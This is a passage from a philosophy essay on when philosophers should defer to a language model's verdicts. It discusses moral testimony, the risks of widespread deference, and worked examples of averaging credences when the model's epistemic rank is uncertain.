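This rule is closer to pre-emption than it sounds, because a user defers when none of the conditions holds. It also doesn't specify how much weight to give the AI when one does. But in philosophy at least one condition nearly always holds. Nobody has validated a model on disputed philosophical questions, and a model's record in mathematics is from a different field. Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify as authorities, and his best examples are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have been through clinical trials.

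Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them. That seems right, since a student who knows nothing about a question loses nothing by adopting a superior's answer, while a specialist may have a new argument to add.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable source. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether you may ask a friend if eating meat is permissible and simply trust her answer. The puzzle is about pure moral testimony, a moral verdict that comes without reasons. Trusting your friend about whether animals can suffer is uncontroversial, as is taking moral advice that you assess for yourself.

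Hills's own objection is that such a verdict doesn't give you moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. To understand why it is wrong to read a friend's diary, for instance, you must be able to follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in your own words. You must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reason (it invades her privacy), give the reason when told the conclusion, and do both in similar cases, such as reading her messages. Someone who knows only that a model condemned reading the diary might not know whether reading the messages is wrong too.

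Hills also thinks that people who act on pure moral testimony deserve less credit. If a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Robert Howell adds that a moral belief acquired this way may not fit a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. But Hills points out that a belief based on intuition may not fit them either, and that trusting someone's word could be a first step towards a better character.

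David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we are obliged to minimise our risk of doing wrong, and so sometimes to defer to a moral expert. Suppose you would act wrongly in 30 of 100 hard cases if you decided for yourself, and in 15 if you followed an expert. By refusing to follow the expert, you would commit 15 more wrongs for the sake of your own understanding. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

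The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that even if a verdict gives you knowledge without understanding, you won't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. A philosopher who learns that a reliable model rejects her view can look for her mistake, and may come to understand the question better. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and the listener doesn't merely defer. Language models seem well suited to cooperative testimony, since a user can keep asking them why.

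The objections about understanding and character don't show that a superior's verdict is likely to be false. If a philosopher has good reason to think a model is right about ethics nine times out of ten, she can't stay 80% confident it is wrong just because she doesn't understand its verdict. The objections may still give her a reason to keep working on the question. They apply to free will as much as to ethics, because philosophers usually want to know why a view is true as well as whether it is.

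Widespread deference could also harm the profession. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that AI could erode people's cognitive skills, and Lange fears that experts who always defer will lose the ability to catch an AI's mistakes. Deference would also reduce the number of independent opinions, since 100 philosophers who adopted one model's verdict would provide no more evidence than the model alone. Philosophers could reduce this problem by stating what they thought before they consulted the model.

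A philosopher who suspends judgement about whether eating meat is permissible still has to decide what to eat. If she thinks the model's conclusion that eating meat is wrong has a good chance of being correct, she might choose vegetables without accepting that conclusion, because eating vegetables is permissible on either view.

### When the ranking is uncertain

Since nobody has a good record of models' reliability in philosophy, a philosopher will usually have to divide her confidence among the three rankings. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.8 to the claim that free will is compatible with determinism, and a model gives it 0.2. Let her new credence be a weighted average of the two, with the model's weight depending on its rank:

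| The model is her | Probability | Weight of the model's opinion | Her new credence if she knew this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Inferior | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Superior | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 |

The average weight is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46

Her new credence is therefore:

0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.2 ≈ 0.52

She ends up almost undecided, although she thinks the model is more likely to be her inferior than her superior. These inputs are invented, and some matter more than others. If she accepted pre-emption and gave a superior all the weight, her credence would be 0.51, so the dispute about pre-emption hardly affects her. But if she put the probability that the model is her inferior at 0.8, and the probabilities that it is her peer or her superior at 0.1 each, she would stay at 0.67. If she accepts Christensen's Independence principle, she must choose these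 probabilities without relying on her own reasoning about free will.

Linear averaging is a simplification with known faults. One is that the result can depend on the order in which she meets people. Suppose she starts at 0.8 and splits the difference with a peer at 0.2, then with a peer at 0.6. She moves to 0.5 and then to 0.55. If she meets the same peers in the opposite order, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.45. She can avoid this by remembering everyone's original credence and averaging all three at once, which gives 0.53.

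Averaging also can't make anyone more confident than the most confident person in the group. Suppose two people start at even odds and each reaches a credence of 0.8 from independent evidence. Their combined evidence gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, but their average credence is still 0.8. So 0.52 is only a rough guide to how far the philosopher should move.

### Verdicts and arguments

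The philosopher needs these weights only for the model's verdict. If the verdict comes with an argument, she can assess that directly. Suppose the model's objection is that her argument uses "free" to mean "uncaused" in one premise and "not forced" in another. She can reread the premises to check, and if the objection is correct, her argument fails even if the model is her inferior. A philosopher who dismissed every objection from an inferior would miss the good ones. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, human judges rejected most of Claude's counterexamples, but the one about the stressed poker player succeeded.

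A sound objection to a philosopher's argument doesn't show that her conclusion is false. The more her credence in the conclusion rested on that argument, the further it should fall. A model that is her epistemic superior can also give a bad argument for a true conclusion. If she finds the flaw, she should set the argument aside, but she may still give the model's conclusion some weight unless the model seems to have relied on that argument to reach it.

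If a philosopher changes her view because she finds the model's argument convincing, she shouldn't then change it by the same amount again because of the model's verdict. The verdict was evidence partly because it suggested that there might be a good argument for that side, and she has now seen the argument. The model's agreement may still be some evidence that she has judged the argument correctly, just as a forensic expert's opinion adds to the evidence the expert examined by indicating what that evidence supports.

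People don't always separate verdicts from arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced users' judgements whether or not it gave reasons, and attributes this influence to the dilemma itself rather than to the chatbot's ability to argue. Philosophers may be better at ignoring unsupported advice, but irrelevant wording has influenced their judgements too, which is a reason for doubt. One precaution is to ask the model for the best arguments on both sides before asking for its verdict.

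The model's rank matters again when its argument includes something the philosopher can't check. She can look up a claim about what most Kant scholars think, and a program can check a long formal proof. But if a premise rests only on how a case strikes people, and it doesn't strike her that way, she has to decide how much weight to give the model's verdict on it.
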